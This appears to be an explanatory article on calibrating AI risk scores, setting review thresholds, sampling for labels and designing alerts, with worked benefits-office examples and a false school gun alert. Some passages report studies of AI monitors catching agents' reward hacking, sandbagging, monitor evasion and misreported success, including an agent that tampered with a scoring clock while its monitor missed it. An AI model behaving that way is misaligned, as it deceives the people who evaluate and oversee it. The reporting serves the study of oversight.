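Brier scores from different settings are hard to compare because the uncertainty term depends on the base rate. A system that always logs the base rate gets 0.25 when half of all cases are true and 0.0412 in the office. Dividing a system's Brier score by this baseline and subtracting the result from 1 gives a scaled score, where 0 is no better than always logging the base rate and 1 is perfect. The office's raw scores reach 0.18 on this scale.

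Recalibration here replaces each raw score with the observed rate of its group, and the last row of the table shows what the office gains from it. All later calculations for the office use the recalibrated scores of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The order of the applications is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.86. However, the office needs to reconsider its threshold of 0.70, which selected 200 applications on the raw scores and would select only 50 now.

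The value in the reliability column is zero because the office set the new scores to match this month's results. The office can find out whether those scores are calibrated only by testing them on applications from another month.

### Noise and the choice of groups

The top group contains only 50 applications, even in a complete review of one month. With 45 errors among them, the 95% confidence interval for the group's error rate runs from 78% to 97%, so the data could not have ruled out a score of 0.95.

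Small samples also inflate the calibration error, because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in opposite directions do not cancel. If the office tested perfectly calibrated scores on 500 randomly chosen applications, using the same six groups, the calibration error would average about 0.014. A provider that reports a calibration error should therefore state the sample size, and preferably a confidence interval.

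A significance test is a poor substitute. According to the 2024 guidance, it can miss serious miscalibration in a small sample and flag a trivial deviation as significant in a very large one. The guidance calls the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long a standard choice in medicine, outdated.

Most systems log more than six different values, so the analyst has to choose where each group, or bin, begins and ends. Bins that are too wide can hide miscalibration. Suppose 500 applications score 0.2 and 40% of them contain an error, while another 500 score 0.4 and 20% contain one. A bin that holds both has an average score of 0.3 and an observed rate of 30%, so its gap is zero even though the scores rank the two groups backwards. In the office's table, the raw scores are too high everywhere, so the gaps don't cancel out, and even a single bin for all applications would give a gap of 0.032.

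Bins that are too narrow hold too few cases. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) works out the trade-off between narrow and wide bins for forecasts of continuous quantities. In one example, with 5,000 test cases and an error that swings up and down 50 times across the scale, the formula allows at most 303 bins. The formula does not apply to yes-or-no outcomes, but the same trade-off arises there.

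Ten bins of equal width, a common default, work badly for rare events. Rafe and Das found that for a rare fact, nearly all answers landed on two or three values at the bottom of the scale. Putting the same number of cases in each bin avoids empty bins, but it can group very different scores together at the top of the scale.

No choice of bins fully solves this problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that, when scores can take any value within some interval, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the calibration error without further assumptions, however large the sample. With scores such as 0.83142, hardly any two cases share a score, and the true rate could in principle change abruptly between neighbouring values.

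Their own measure sorts the cases by score, without binning them, and multiplies each case's deviation (outcome minus score) by the next case's. These products average zero if the scores are calibrated. If scores in some range are too high or too low, neighbouring deviations tend to have the same sign, so the products are positive on average. The measure's expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls far short only if the miscalibration changes wildly from one score to the next, which seems unlikely for ordinary models.

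The proof does not apply to scores that take only a few values. Jev returns at most 100 different probabilities, so Rafe and Das grouped its answers by exact value. An office whose system rounds to two decimals can do the same if it has enough cases at each value.

### Subgroups and disputed labels

Scores can match the observed rate in every row of the table and still be wrong for particular groups. In the table, 90 of the 300 applications with a recalibrated score of 0.30 contain an error. Suppose 100 of the 300 come from applicants who filled in the form in a second language, and 50 of those contain an error. Of the other 200, 40 contain an error. The true rates are then 50% and 20%, so a score of 0.30 is too low for the first group and too high for the second. If the office reviews only applications with higher scores, the second-language applicants will have far more uncorrected errors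 per application, and perhaps more lost benefits.

Calibrating scores for every combination of characteristics is practically impossible, as the 2024 guidance acknowledges, so someone has to choose which subgroups to check. The malnutrition study checked race, gender, hospital, hospital type and payor type. It also corrected for the number of comparisons, because if you test 20 subgroups, one will often look miscalibrated by chance.

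The bigger obstacle is usually having too few cases. Even if reviewers check everyone, a subgroup that makes up 5% of applicants contributes only about 21 errors a month. Rafe and Das checked Jev's answers to 16 yes-or-no questions against human labels, but had at least 20 true cases for only 11 of the questions and did not try to recalibrate the other five separately. Jev's calibration error varied by question, from 0.011 for mentions of pregnancy to 0.055 for cited witnesses.

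The outcome labels may be in doubt, since two careful reviewers can disagree about whether an ambiguous income statement needs correcting. Dropping such cases probably makes the system look better than it is, as with the crash reports. It is fairer to calculate the result both ways. Suppose that among the 150 applications with a score of 0.60, reviewers agree on 84 errors and 54 correct forms and disagree about 12. The observed error rate is 56% if the 12 are counted as correct and 64% if they are counted as errors, and the score is compatible with both.

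Rafe and Das checked how much the disputed and unclear judgments affected their accuracy results for Jev. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.908 when they left those judgments out, 0.875 when they counted them all as errors by the model, and 0.912 when they counted them all as correct.

In some cases the correct answer can no longer be established, for instance because an applicant withdrew before anyone checked the form. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a more serious example, neurological patients whose chances of recovery remain unknown because of decisions about their treatment. It evaluates the certain cases with the usual measures and the uncertain ones separately, against experts' estimates of what would have happened. An office could also report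 its uncertain cases separately, as long as it labels the estimates as estimates.

Existing records can also be a poor source of labels. Texas police fill in coded fields alongside the written report, and these fields often omit facts that the report states. On drug involvement, Jev's agreement by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance) was 0.48 with the coded field but 0.96 with people who had read the same reports. For most questions, calibration error was similar against both sets of labels, but finding that out required the second set.

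### When only alerted cases have labels

The office could make its table only because reviewers checked every application for a month. In an ordinary month, they open only the alerts. At the old threshold of 0.70 on the raw scores, they would open 200 applications, of which 135 contain an error. The office could then calculate an alert precision of 67.5% and check the calibration of the top two groups. The other 9,800 applications contain 295 errors, but the office couldn't learn that number from the log because nobody would have reviewed those applications.

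Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty: a new system has to be evaluated with data collected under the decisions it is supposed to improve. Medical researchers have known for decades about a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises because doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill.

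The few labels that exist for low scores can be worse than none, because they tend to come from complaints and appeals. Suppose the true error rate in the lowest group is 1%, but 40 applicants from that group complain and reviewers find errors in 16 of their applications. A table built from these labels would show an error rate of 40%, and an analyst might conclude that the system badly underestimates risk.

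Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that selection can even reverse a ranking. They trained three models on heart recordings (ECGs) from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries. Among these patients, the models predicted fairly well who would need a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the same models to patients whom doctors had not sent for further tests and checked who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

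The two sets of figures measure different outcomes, so we cannot tell from them exactly how much performance fell. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is still plausible, and simulations support it. Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model trained on those patients learns this association even though it does not exist among untested patients.

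### The check sample and its cost

The remedy is to draw some cases at random from all decisions, whatever their score, and review them fully. In an ordinary month, only the labels from this check sample represent all of the month's decisions. The reviewers should not see the scores, just as Rafe and Das's coders did not see the model's probabilities or one another's answers.

A check sample of 500 from the office's 10,000 applications would contain about 21 errors, so the office would estimate the base rate at roughly 4.3%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. About 400 of the sampled applications would come from the lowest group, with perhaps 4 errors among them. From these the office could estimate that between 20 and 200 errors remain in that group. That range is wide, but it is much better than no estimate.

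The sample is nearly useless at the top of the scale because it would contain only two or three applications with a score of 0.90. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a similar example of a natural sample of 100 items with 2 defects, where missing one defect changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The office can save work by using the alerts, which reviewers open anyway, and drawing the 500 from the other 9,800 applications. Each sampled application then stands for 19.6 others, including itself. If reviewers find 15 errors among the 500, the calculation is:

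| Source | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 135 | 1 | 135 |
| Sample of the rest | 500 | 15 | 19.6 | 294 |
| Total | 700 | 150 | | 429 |

The base rate is 4.3% with the weights, but would appear to be 21% (150 out of 700) without them. The estimate of 294 missed errors is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 165 to 480. The combined figures are also valid only if reviewers check the alerts as thoroughly as they check the sample.

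The weights depend on how likely each case was to be reviewed, so the log should record that probability. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this in a system that sorts images by quality. Reviewers see the images that the model escalates, and an audit samples those it passes automatically. The log records each image's route and audit probability. When a new model raised the share of images passed automatically from 20% to 42%, reviewers had less to do, and the audits let the company estimate that the share of bad images it missed had fallen slightly.

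Sampling more heavily where cases are scarce also helps. Rafe and Das aimed for 30 to 40 judgments in each of five score ranges and then weighted the results. The weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few judgments with large weights dominate it. Their 2,416 judgments were about as informative as 1,265 from a simple random sample.

Very thin sampling isn't worth the effort it saves, because it weakens the guarantee on what share of errors escape review. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) study a method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* that reviews all low-confidence decisions and spot-checks high-confidence ones at random, adjusting the threshold as it finds errors. They prove a limit on how far the share of errors that escape review can stray from the chosen target. One term in that limit is 1 divided by the product of the spot-check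 rate and the number of errors so far. After 430 errors, this term is about 5 percentage points if the office checks 5% of the high-confidence decisions, and 23 points if it checks 1%.

The time needed to label a check sample depends mostly on the task. The crash report coders needed a median of 7.4 seconds per judgment, so each of the three spent about 3.4 hours on the whole set. Fully reviewing an application takes longer. At 15 minutes each, 500 applications a month would take 125 hours, which is most of a full-time job.

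A precise calibration curve would take even more review time. The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it, but cautions that the right number needs more research. At a base rate of 4.3%, a simple random sample needs about 4,650 applications to include 200 errors. Reviewing them would take more than 1,100 hours, spread over nine months at 500 applications a month. If the provider replaced the model during that time, the office would have to start again.

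## Setting thresholds and risk-situation alerts

Even with calibrated scores, the office still has to decide which applications a person should open. Three in ten applications with a recalibrated score of 0.30 contain an error. Whether that justifies a review depends on what the review costs and how much harm it prevents.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a review costs c and correcting an error avoids harm worth H. If an application contains an error with probability p, reviewing it avoids harm of p · H on average. The review is worth its cost when

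p · H > c, or equivalently p > c / H

In the office, a review costs 20 euros and a caught error saves 80, so the threshold is 20/80 = 0.25. Reviewing an application with a score of 0.30 saves 24 euros on average, 4 more than it costs. At a score of 0.15, a review saves 12 euros on average, 8 less than it costs.

This threshold flags the three highest groups, 500 applications in all. Of these alerts, 225 are justified, a precision of 45%. Another 205 faulty applications go through without review. Catching these errors saves 18,000 euros a month and the reviews cost 10,000, so the office gains 8,000.

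More than half of the alerts are false. If the office stopped reviewing the 300 applications with a score of 0.30, precision would rise to 67.5%, but the monthly gain would fall by 1,200 euros. Each of these reviews costs 20 euros and has a 30% chance of saving 80 euros, so it gains 4 euros on average, even though most of the reviews find nothing.

The same threshold gives a worse result on the raw scores because it also selects the 500 applications with a raw score of 0.30, of which only 15% contain an error. The office gets 1,000 alerts, 300 of them justified. The extra 500 reviews cost 10,000 euros and save 6,000, so the office is 4,000 euros a month worse off than with the recalibrated scores. The office might not notice this loss, because the number of errors found rises from 225 to 300.

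The rule compares the score with a ratio of costs, so it works only if the score is a probability, even when the scores rank the applications well. The office could also keep the raw scores and move the threshold. The line fitted in the calibration test maps a true error rate of 25% to a raw score of about 0.49, and that threshold selects the right 500 applications. But someone would have to redo the conversion whenever the costs changed.

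The estimate of harm can be fairly rough. Any value of H between 67 and 133 euros selects the same 500 applications, because no scores lie between 0.15 and 0.30. Deciding whose losses to count is harder. The 80 euros might be only what the office pays to correct an error later. If each error also costs the applicant 300 euros in delayed benefits, H is 380 euros and the threshold falls to 0.053. Another 500 applications, those with a recalibrated score of 0.15, are then well worth reviewing.

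The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find only 80%, reviewing a faulty application saves 64 euros on average, and the threshold rises to 0.31. The office should then stop reviewing applications with a score of 0.30, or find out why its reviewers miss so many errors.

### Other ways to choose a threshold

Many organisations choose their threshold by other methods, without estimating these costs. The table shows those methods applied to the office's recalibrated scores, assuming the office has staff for 200 reviews, a rule requires it to find at least 80% of errors, and the software's default threshold was 0.70.

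| Method | Reviews | Errors caught | Precision | Missed cases | Monthly gain (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule, threshold 0.25 | 500 | 225 | 45% | 205 | 8,000 |
| Fixed capacity, 200 highest scores | 200 | 135 | 67.5% | 295 | 6,800 |
| Required detection, scores of 0.05 or more | 2,000 | 350 | 17.5% | 80 | −12,000 |
| Vendor's default, threshold 0.70 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 385 | 2,600 |

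The vendor's default has by far the best precision of the four methods, so anyone who judged them by precision alone would choose it, even though it misses 90% of the errors.

A fixed capacity is the easiest method to run, since the number of reviewers rarely changes from month to month. It needs only a good ranking, so it selects the same applications from raw and recalibrated scores. It also costs the office little, since the other 300 reviews would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each and add only 1,200 euros. However, the number of reviews does not change with the number of errors. If a badly designed new form doubled the errors, the office would still review only 200 applications.

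METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used models as monitors to search the records of AI agents for misbehaviour. Its researchers estimated that they could handle false alerts on around 5% of harmless runs. At that false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and 78% of sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly. Even at a fixed rate, the number of false alerts to review grows with the number of runs. A 5% rate produces 50 false alerts in 1,000 harmless runs and 5,000 in 100,000.

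METR also found that the monitors were poorly calibrated and rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10. Thresholds of 3 and 7 would therefore select nearly the same runs, so changing the threshold would do little to help a team match the number of alerts to its staff.

A required detection rate makes sense where a missed case is so harmful that nobody wants to put a price on it, but the requirement still implies a price. To catch 350 errors instead of 300, the office has to review another 1,000 applications at a cost of 20,000 euros, or 400 euros for each additional error. If that seems far too much to spend on catching an error on a form, the 80% requirement is too high.

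A detection rate is also hard to check, because it depends on the number of missed cases. In the earlier example, the office caught 135 errors and estimated that it had missed between about 165 and 480, so its detection rate could have been from 22% to 45%.

The vendor's default threshold is available on the first day, before the office has any outcome labels, and the vendor may have tested it with many customers. But the vendor doesn't know what a review or an error costs in this office. A default of 0.50, which is common for systems that choose between two classes, fits the cost rule only if an error costs exactly twice as much as a review. A default is also chosen for a particular set of scores, so it no longer fits once the office recalibrates them.

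The fifth method, the reject option, uses two thresholds. The computer scientist C. K. Chow developed the theory in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. "Reject" here means that the machine makes no decision and leaves the case to a person, so an office that handles applications should probably use another word. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of t, Chow's rule is to refer a case when the most probable answer has a probability below 1 − t.

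Suppose the office also lets the system send faulty applications back to the applicant automatically, and that wrongly returning a correct one does 100 euros of harm. The average costs of the three options are then:

- passing the application: 80p
- returning it: 100(1 − p)
- reviewing it: 20

Passing an application costs least when its score is below 0.25, and returning it costs least when its score is above 0.80. The office reviews the 450 applications in between and returns the 50 with a score of 0.90. Its monthly gain rises from 8,000 to 8,500 euros. The two thresholds would meet if a review cost about 44 euros, and above that cost no application would go to a human.

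Getting the extra 500 euros means that five people a month have a correct application returned without anyone having looked at it. The office also stops collecting outcome labels for its highest scores, so the check sample has to include both returned and passed applications.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

The office sends only 2.9% of its correct applications to review, yet 55% of its alerts are false. There are simply far more correct applications than faulty ones. If b is the base rate, d the share of true cases that raise an alert and f the false-positive rate, then

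alert precision = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

Take a detector that catches 90% of true cases and has a false-positive rate of 5%, and apply it to 10,000 cases:

| Base rate | True cases | Justified alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A vendor that tests it on data with as many true cases as false ones can truthfully report a precision of 95%, while a customer with a base rate of 0.1% will find that 98% of the alerts are false. In the bottom row, only a lower false-positive rate would help much, because catching the last 10% of true cases would add just one justified alert.

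Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's test with newer models. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts the detection rates at about 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

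Precision could well be lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If one of these behaviours occurred in 2% of 10,000 sessions, a monitor that caught 98% of cases with a 5% false-positive rate would produce 196 correct alerts and 490 false alarms. These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang's two behaviours are not the ones in METR's data and may be harder or easier to detect.

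Hall and Thompson think the models are better suited to estimating how common misbehaviour is than to catching every case. Even then, the share of sessions with an alert is not the answer. In the illustration, 6.9% of sessions raise an alert although only 2% contain misbehaviour. The correction is

base rate = (share with an alert − f) / (d − f)

which gives 2% here. It is very sensitive to f, though. An analyst who believed that the false-positive rate was 4% when it was really 5% would get 3%, half as much again as the true figure.

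### Why low confidence is a poor stand-in for risk

Another common design sends a case to a human when the model's confidence in its own output is low. In the office, the system might refer an application when the more probable of "error" and "no error" has a probability below 0.75. That selects the 450 applications with scores of 0.30 and 0.60 but leaves out the 50 with a score of 0.90, because that score indicates high confidence that they contain an error. The design is reasonable only if the office deals with those 50 in another way.

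Confident errors at the other end of the scale are more troublesome. All 205 cases missed at the threshold of 0.25 have scores of 0.15 or less, so the system's confidence that each application is correct is at least 85%. Better calibration would not remove these errors, because even the lowest group, whose 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, has 80 errors among its 8,000 applications.

When scores are badly calibrated, alerts can miss even blatant cases. METR describes an agent that had to make a program run faster and tampered with the clock used for scoring, so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster than it did. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a score of 0 out of 10 for cheating and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers. No threshold above 0 would have caught it, and a threshold of 0 would send every run to a human. Only other checks, such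 as reviewing a random sample of runs or testing separately for changes to the clock, can catch cases like this.

Confidence also leaves out the stakes. The cost rule can include them if the office estimates the harm for each application separately:

| Application | Score | Harm if an error goes through | Average harm avoided | Review at 20 euros? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 0.30 | 80 euros | 24 euros | yes |
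| Claim that pays a family's rent | 0.05 | 1,000 euros | 50 euros | yes |
| Change of a contact telephone number | 0.60 | 15 euros | 9 euros | no |

The rent claim has the lowest score and the strongest case for a review. A system that used only confidence scores would pass the rent claim, which has 95% confidence, and refer the telephone number for review.

Calibration at the bottom of the scale matters more when the possible harm is serious. The rent claim's raw score was 0.10, twice the true rate, so using it would double the estimate of the harm avoided. The decision on this claim would be the same, but for a claim with a harm of 300 euros, the estimate would be 30 euros instead of 15, and the office would pay for a review that isn't worth it.

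Estimating harm for every application is a lot of work, and the estimates will be crude. Sorting applications into three or four classes of harm, each with its own threshold, would give much of the same benefit. The log then has to record both the class and the threshold. Otherwise, an auditor who sees an alert at 0.05 next to an application that passed at 0.60 will suspect a fault.

### Alerts about the system as a whole

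An alert about a single case prompts a reviewer to open one application. A system alert reports a pattern across many cases and should go to someone who can change the threshold, suspend automatic handling or call the provider. The risk situations in Article 12 of the AI Act mostly call for system alerts, because the legal term describes a product rather than a single case.

| Condition | Example in the office | Are outcome labels necessary? |
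|---|---|---|
| Drift in the inputs | the share of self-employed applicants doubles | no |
| Drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes | a new income rule makes a previously correct entry wrong | yes |
| Out-of-domain inputs | forms arrive for a benefit that was not in the training data | no |
| Unequal errors between groups | applicants who use a second language have more uncorrected errors | yes, for each group |

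The same signal can serve both purposes. A single form for an unknown benefit is worth opening, but two hundred in a week suggest that the office has started using the system for something its developers did not build it for. The scores on all two hundred are then doubtful, including the low ones.

Case alerts do not show whether one group has more missed errors than another, because the missed errors are in applications that raised no alert. In the earlier example, half of the second-language applications with a score of 0.30 contained an error, compared with a fifth of the others. At a threshold of 0.25, the office reviews all of them, so the difference does no harm. If the office cuts back to 200 reviews, it passes all 300 applications with that score without review. Fifty of the 100 second-language applicants then have an uncorrected error, compared with 40 of the other 200. A change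 of threshold is therefore a good time to compare missed cases across groups.

In principle, the cost rule also applies to system alerts. Suppose an investigation costs 2,000 euros, and a fault such as the use of raw scores costs 4,000 euros a month and would otherwise go unnoticed for five months. The investigation is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 10%. But the office will see such faults too rarely to estimate this chance accurately, let alone check that the estimate is calibrated.

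Organisations often base limits on normal variation. If each of the 10,000 applications independently has a 5% chance of raising an alert, the monthly total will be between 435 and 565 in 99.7% of months. A total outside that range is a sensible trigger for a system alert, although the true range is somewhat wider because related applications tend to raise alerts together.

False alarms add up here too. An office that checked ten unrelated figures on each of 250 working days, all with limits this strict, would get about seven false system alerts a year. If a real fault occurs once in two years, more than nine in ten system alerts will be false. That may be acceptable at 2,000 euros each, but the people who receive the alerts should know that most will be false.

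### The false gun alert at a Maryland school

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gave this timeline for the evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system, made by the company Omnilert, issues the alert |
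| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the students' lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards four boys, then handcuffed and searched them. According to the complaint, the officers had not seen the cancellation.

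Trained human reviewers looked at the images and reached the right conclusion within two minutes, but their correction did not reach the people who acted on the alert. According to the Baltimore Banner's account of the explanation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after the police had reported that the school grounds were clear.

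The school system also stated that staff outside the safety office receive these alerts only for awareness. The principal was therefore not supposed to act on the alert, but received the same kind of warning as the people who were. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the Omnilert app so that they see alerts in the same format, and holding training twice a year. Putting the current status on the image itself would also help, because anyone who opened a cancelled alert would see that it was cancelled.

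The case also shows how few flags require action when real threats are rare. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. If both rates hold for the same period, fewer than 4 in 10,000 initial flags required such a call. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts were not mistakes, because they concerned replica guns or objects worth a closer look.

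The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. One false alert can't show that this score was wrong, but because the system's alerts so rarely require the police, scores that high would need strong evidence to support them.

Missed guns are much harder to count. A student injured in a shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and failed to detect the gunman's weapon. No court has ruled on the claim. The alert log doesn't show how often the system misses a gun, and a random sample of footage from thousands of cameras would almost never contain one. Staged tests with replica weapons are therefore probably the only practical way to estimate the detection rate.

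### What an alert should display

Experiments on AI advice suggest what else to show the person who receives an alert. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), apparently the original report of the experiment, participants made 40 predictions with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time, and their bonus depended on their results.

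People made better decisions when they were told how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. The information about similar cases was especially useful when the AI was wrong but confident, because the confidence score then misleads users.

The participants who decided better did not report understanding the AI any better, so asking reviewers whether a display is helpful may be a poor way to choose one. Comparing reviewers' decisions with outcome labels would be safer.

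Showing the AI's uncertainty about each case can also help, though perhaps not by much. In the experiment reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw the AI's predictions were clearly more accurate than people without AI help. Those who also saw its uncertainty were slightly more accurate still (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance), and their confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy more closely.

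Neither experiment reproduces the situation of a reviewer who opens alerts all day for months, and the size of the benefit in an office is anyone's guess. Still, the results argue against the single line "system accuracy: 95%" that an alert could easily carry. For application 20418, whose raw score of 0.83 falls in the group with a recalibrated score of 0.60, an alert might display this:

| Field | Display |
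|---|---|
| Status | open, last updated 10:42 |
| Who acts | reviewer on duty; all others for information only |
| Possible problem | declared income does not match the attached statement |
| Score | 0.60; about 6 in 10 applications with this score contain an error |
| Similar past cases | 12 errors in 40 fully reviewed applications from self-employed people with this score |
| Harm if missed | ordinary claim, about 80 euros |

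The figures for similar cases have to come from full reviews by people who did not see the display, or the system's earlier advice will influence the evidence about its reliability. The figures are also imprecise because they rest on few cases. With 12 errors in 40 applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 45%. This is enough to doubt the score of 0.60 for this applicant, but the interval includes the threshold of 0.25, so we can't tell whether the true chance of an error is above it.

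## How scores lose calibration while the system runs

The office recalibrated its scores to match one month's results. The scores stay accurate only as long as the applications, the rules for judging them and the software remain much as they were that month. Changes to the software are the easiest to overlook, because they can happen without anyone in the office touching it.

### Changes in the cases

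A change in the base rate alone can make scores wrong. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model comes from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, and a hospital where 20% have it starts to use it. Its scores will be too low there. If sick patients look the same in both hospitals, and healthy patients do too, Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. The higher base rate multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by

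(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25

A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43. In the second hospital, a patient with that score has odds of 0.96, which is a 49% chance of sepsis. The AUROC is the same in both hospitals, but the second hospital's log has more high scores, which is a clue that more of its patients are sick.

A change in the mix of inputs can make scores less well calibrated unless the model gives each type of case its own correct probability, which few models do. In the earlier example, 100 of the 300 applications with a score of 0.30 came from second-language applicants, whose error rate was 50%, against 20% for the others. If the office takes over a new district and 200 of the 300 now come from second-language applicants, the 300 applications will contain 120 errors instead of 90. The true error rate is then 40%, although no applicant has become more likely to make a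 mistake.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, as with the new income rule in the office. Guan and colleagues mention new clinical guidelines that lead doctors to diagnose the same findings differently.

Some relations that a model learns break easily because they have little to do with the cases themselves. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures in X-ray images with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared images from similar patients that also matched on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the AUROC fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders go with fractures. A new scanner could therefore make the scores less reliable even if the hospital's patients stayed the same.

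Scores can even lose calibration because the system works. Van Calster and colleagues point out in a 2023 article that if doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent the event, fewer high-risk patients have it, and the predictions look too high. The office has less of this problem because a review finds errors already in the form rather than preventing them. But applicants whose forms have been corrected may make fewer mistakes the next time.

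Moving a model to a new place tends to cause several of these changes at once. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that still ranked patients well at another centre, with an AUROC of nearly 0.90. But its calibration slope there was only 0.30, and only 61% as many events occurred as it predicted.

### A month in which the odds of error double

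Suppose that a new rule doubles the odds of an error in every score group, while applicants fill in the form exactly as before. The system receives the same inputs, so it logs the same scores. A group with a true error rate of p now has a rate of 2p / (1 + p):

| Score | Applications | Errors before | Errors after | True rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 80 | 158 | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 95 | 9.5% |
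| 0.15 | 500 | 75 | 130 | 26.1% |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 138 | 46.2% |
| 0.60 | 150 | 90 | 113 | 75.0% |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 47 | 94.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 430 | 682 | 6.8% |

The office keeps its threshold of 0.25 and reviews the same 500 applications a month. Its figures change as follows:

| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 225 | 298 |
| Alert precision | 45% | 60% |
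| Alerts closed without correction | 275 | 202 |
| Gain from reviews (euros) | 8,000 | 13,900 |
| Missed cases | 205 | 384 |
| Share of errors caught | 52% | 44% |
| Harm from missed cases (euros) | 16,400 | 30,700 |

The office can calculate every figure down to the gain from reviews using its alerts alone, and all of those figures stay the same or improve. A manager could truthfully report the best month since the system was installed, even though the number of people with an uncorrected error has almost doubled. Precision rises only because errors have become more common. Reviewers catch the additional errors above the threshold and count them as successes, but nobody opens the applications below it that contain the rest.

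Other familiar checks don't help much either. The distribution of scores is identical, so a label-free monitor, which watches only inputs or scores, has nothing to detect. The AUROC falls only from 0.86 to 0.84. The calibration error is 0.025, lower than the 0.032 of the original raw scores, because the large lowest group again dominates the average, but among the 500 alerts the gap is 0.15. The clearest sign is the calibration intercept, which rises from 0 to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, while the slope stays at 1. However, the office needs outcome labels for all kinds of application, including those it normally passes, to estimate the intercept.

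Moving the threshold would reduce the harm only slightly. Applications with a score of 0.15 now have a true error rate of 26%, just above the 25% at which a review pays for itself, so reviewing them would gain the office only about 430 euros a month. Nearly all the extra harm comes from the errors themselves. Knowing about the increase in errors would be far more valuable, because the office could then explain the new rule on the form.

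The same indicators also mislead when errors become less common. If the odds of an error halved, perhaps because of a better form, missed cases would fall from 205 to 106, so fewer applicants would have an uncorrected error. But alert precision, the office's most visible figure, would fall from 45% to 32%.

### Changes to the system

Many organisations send their cases to a language model on another company's servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that the provider can change the model's weights, its safety policies or the infrastructure behind it while customers keep using the same address. Even an unchanged model can give different results on different hardware. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) attributes this to rounding in the calculations and notes that customers usually cannot control the numerical precision.

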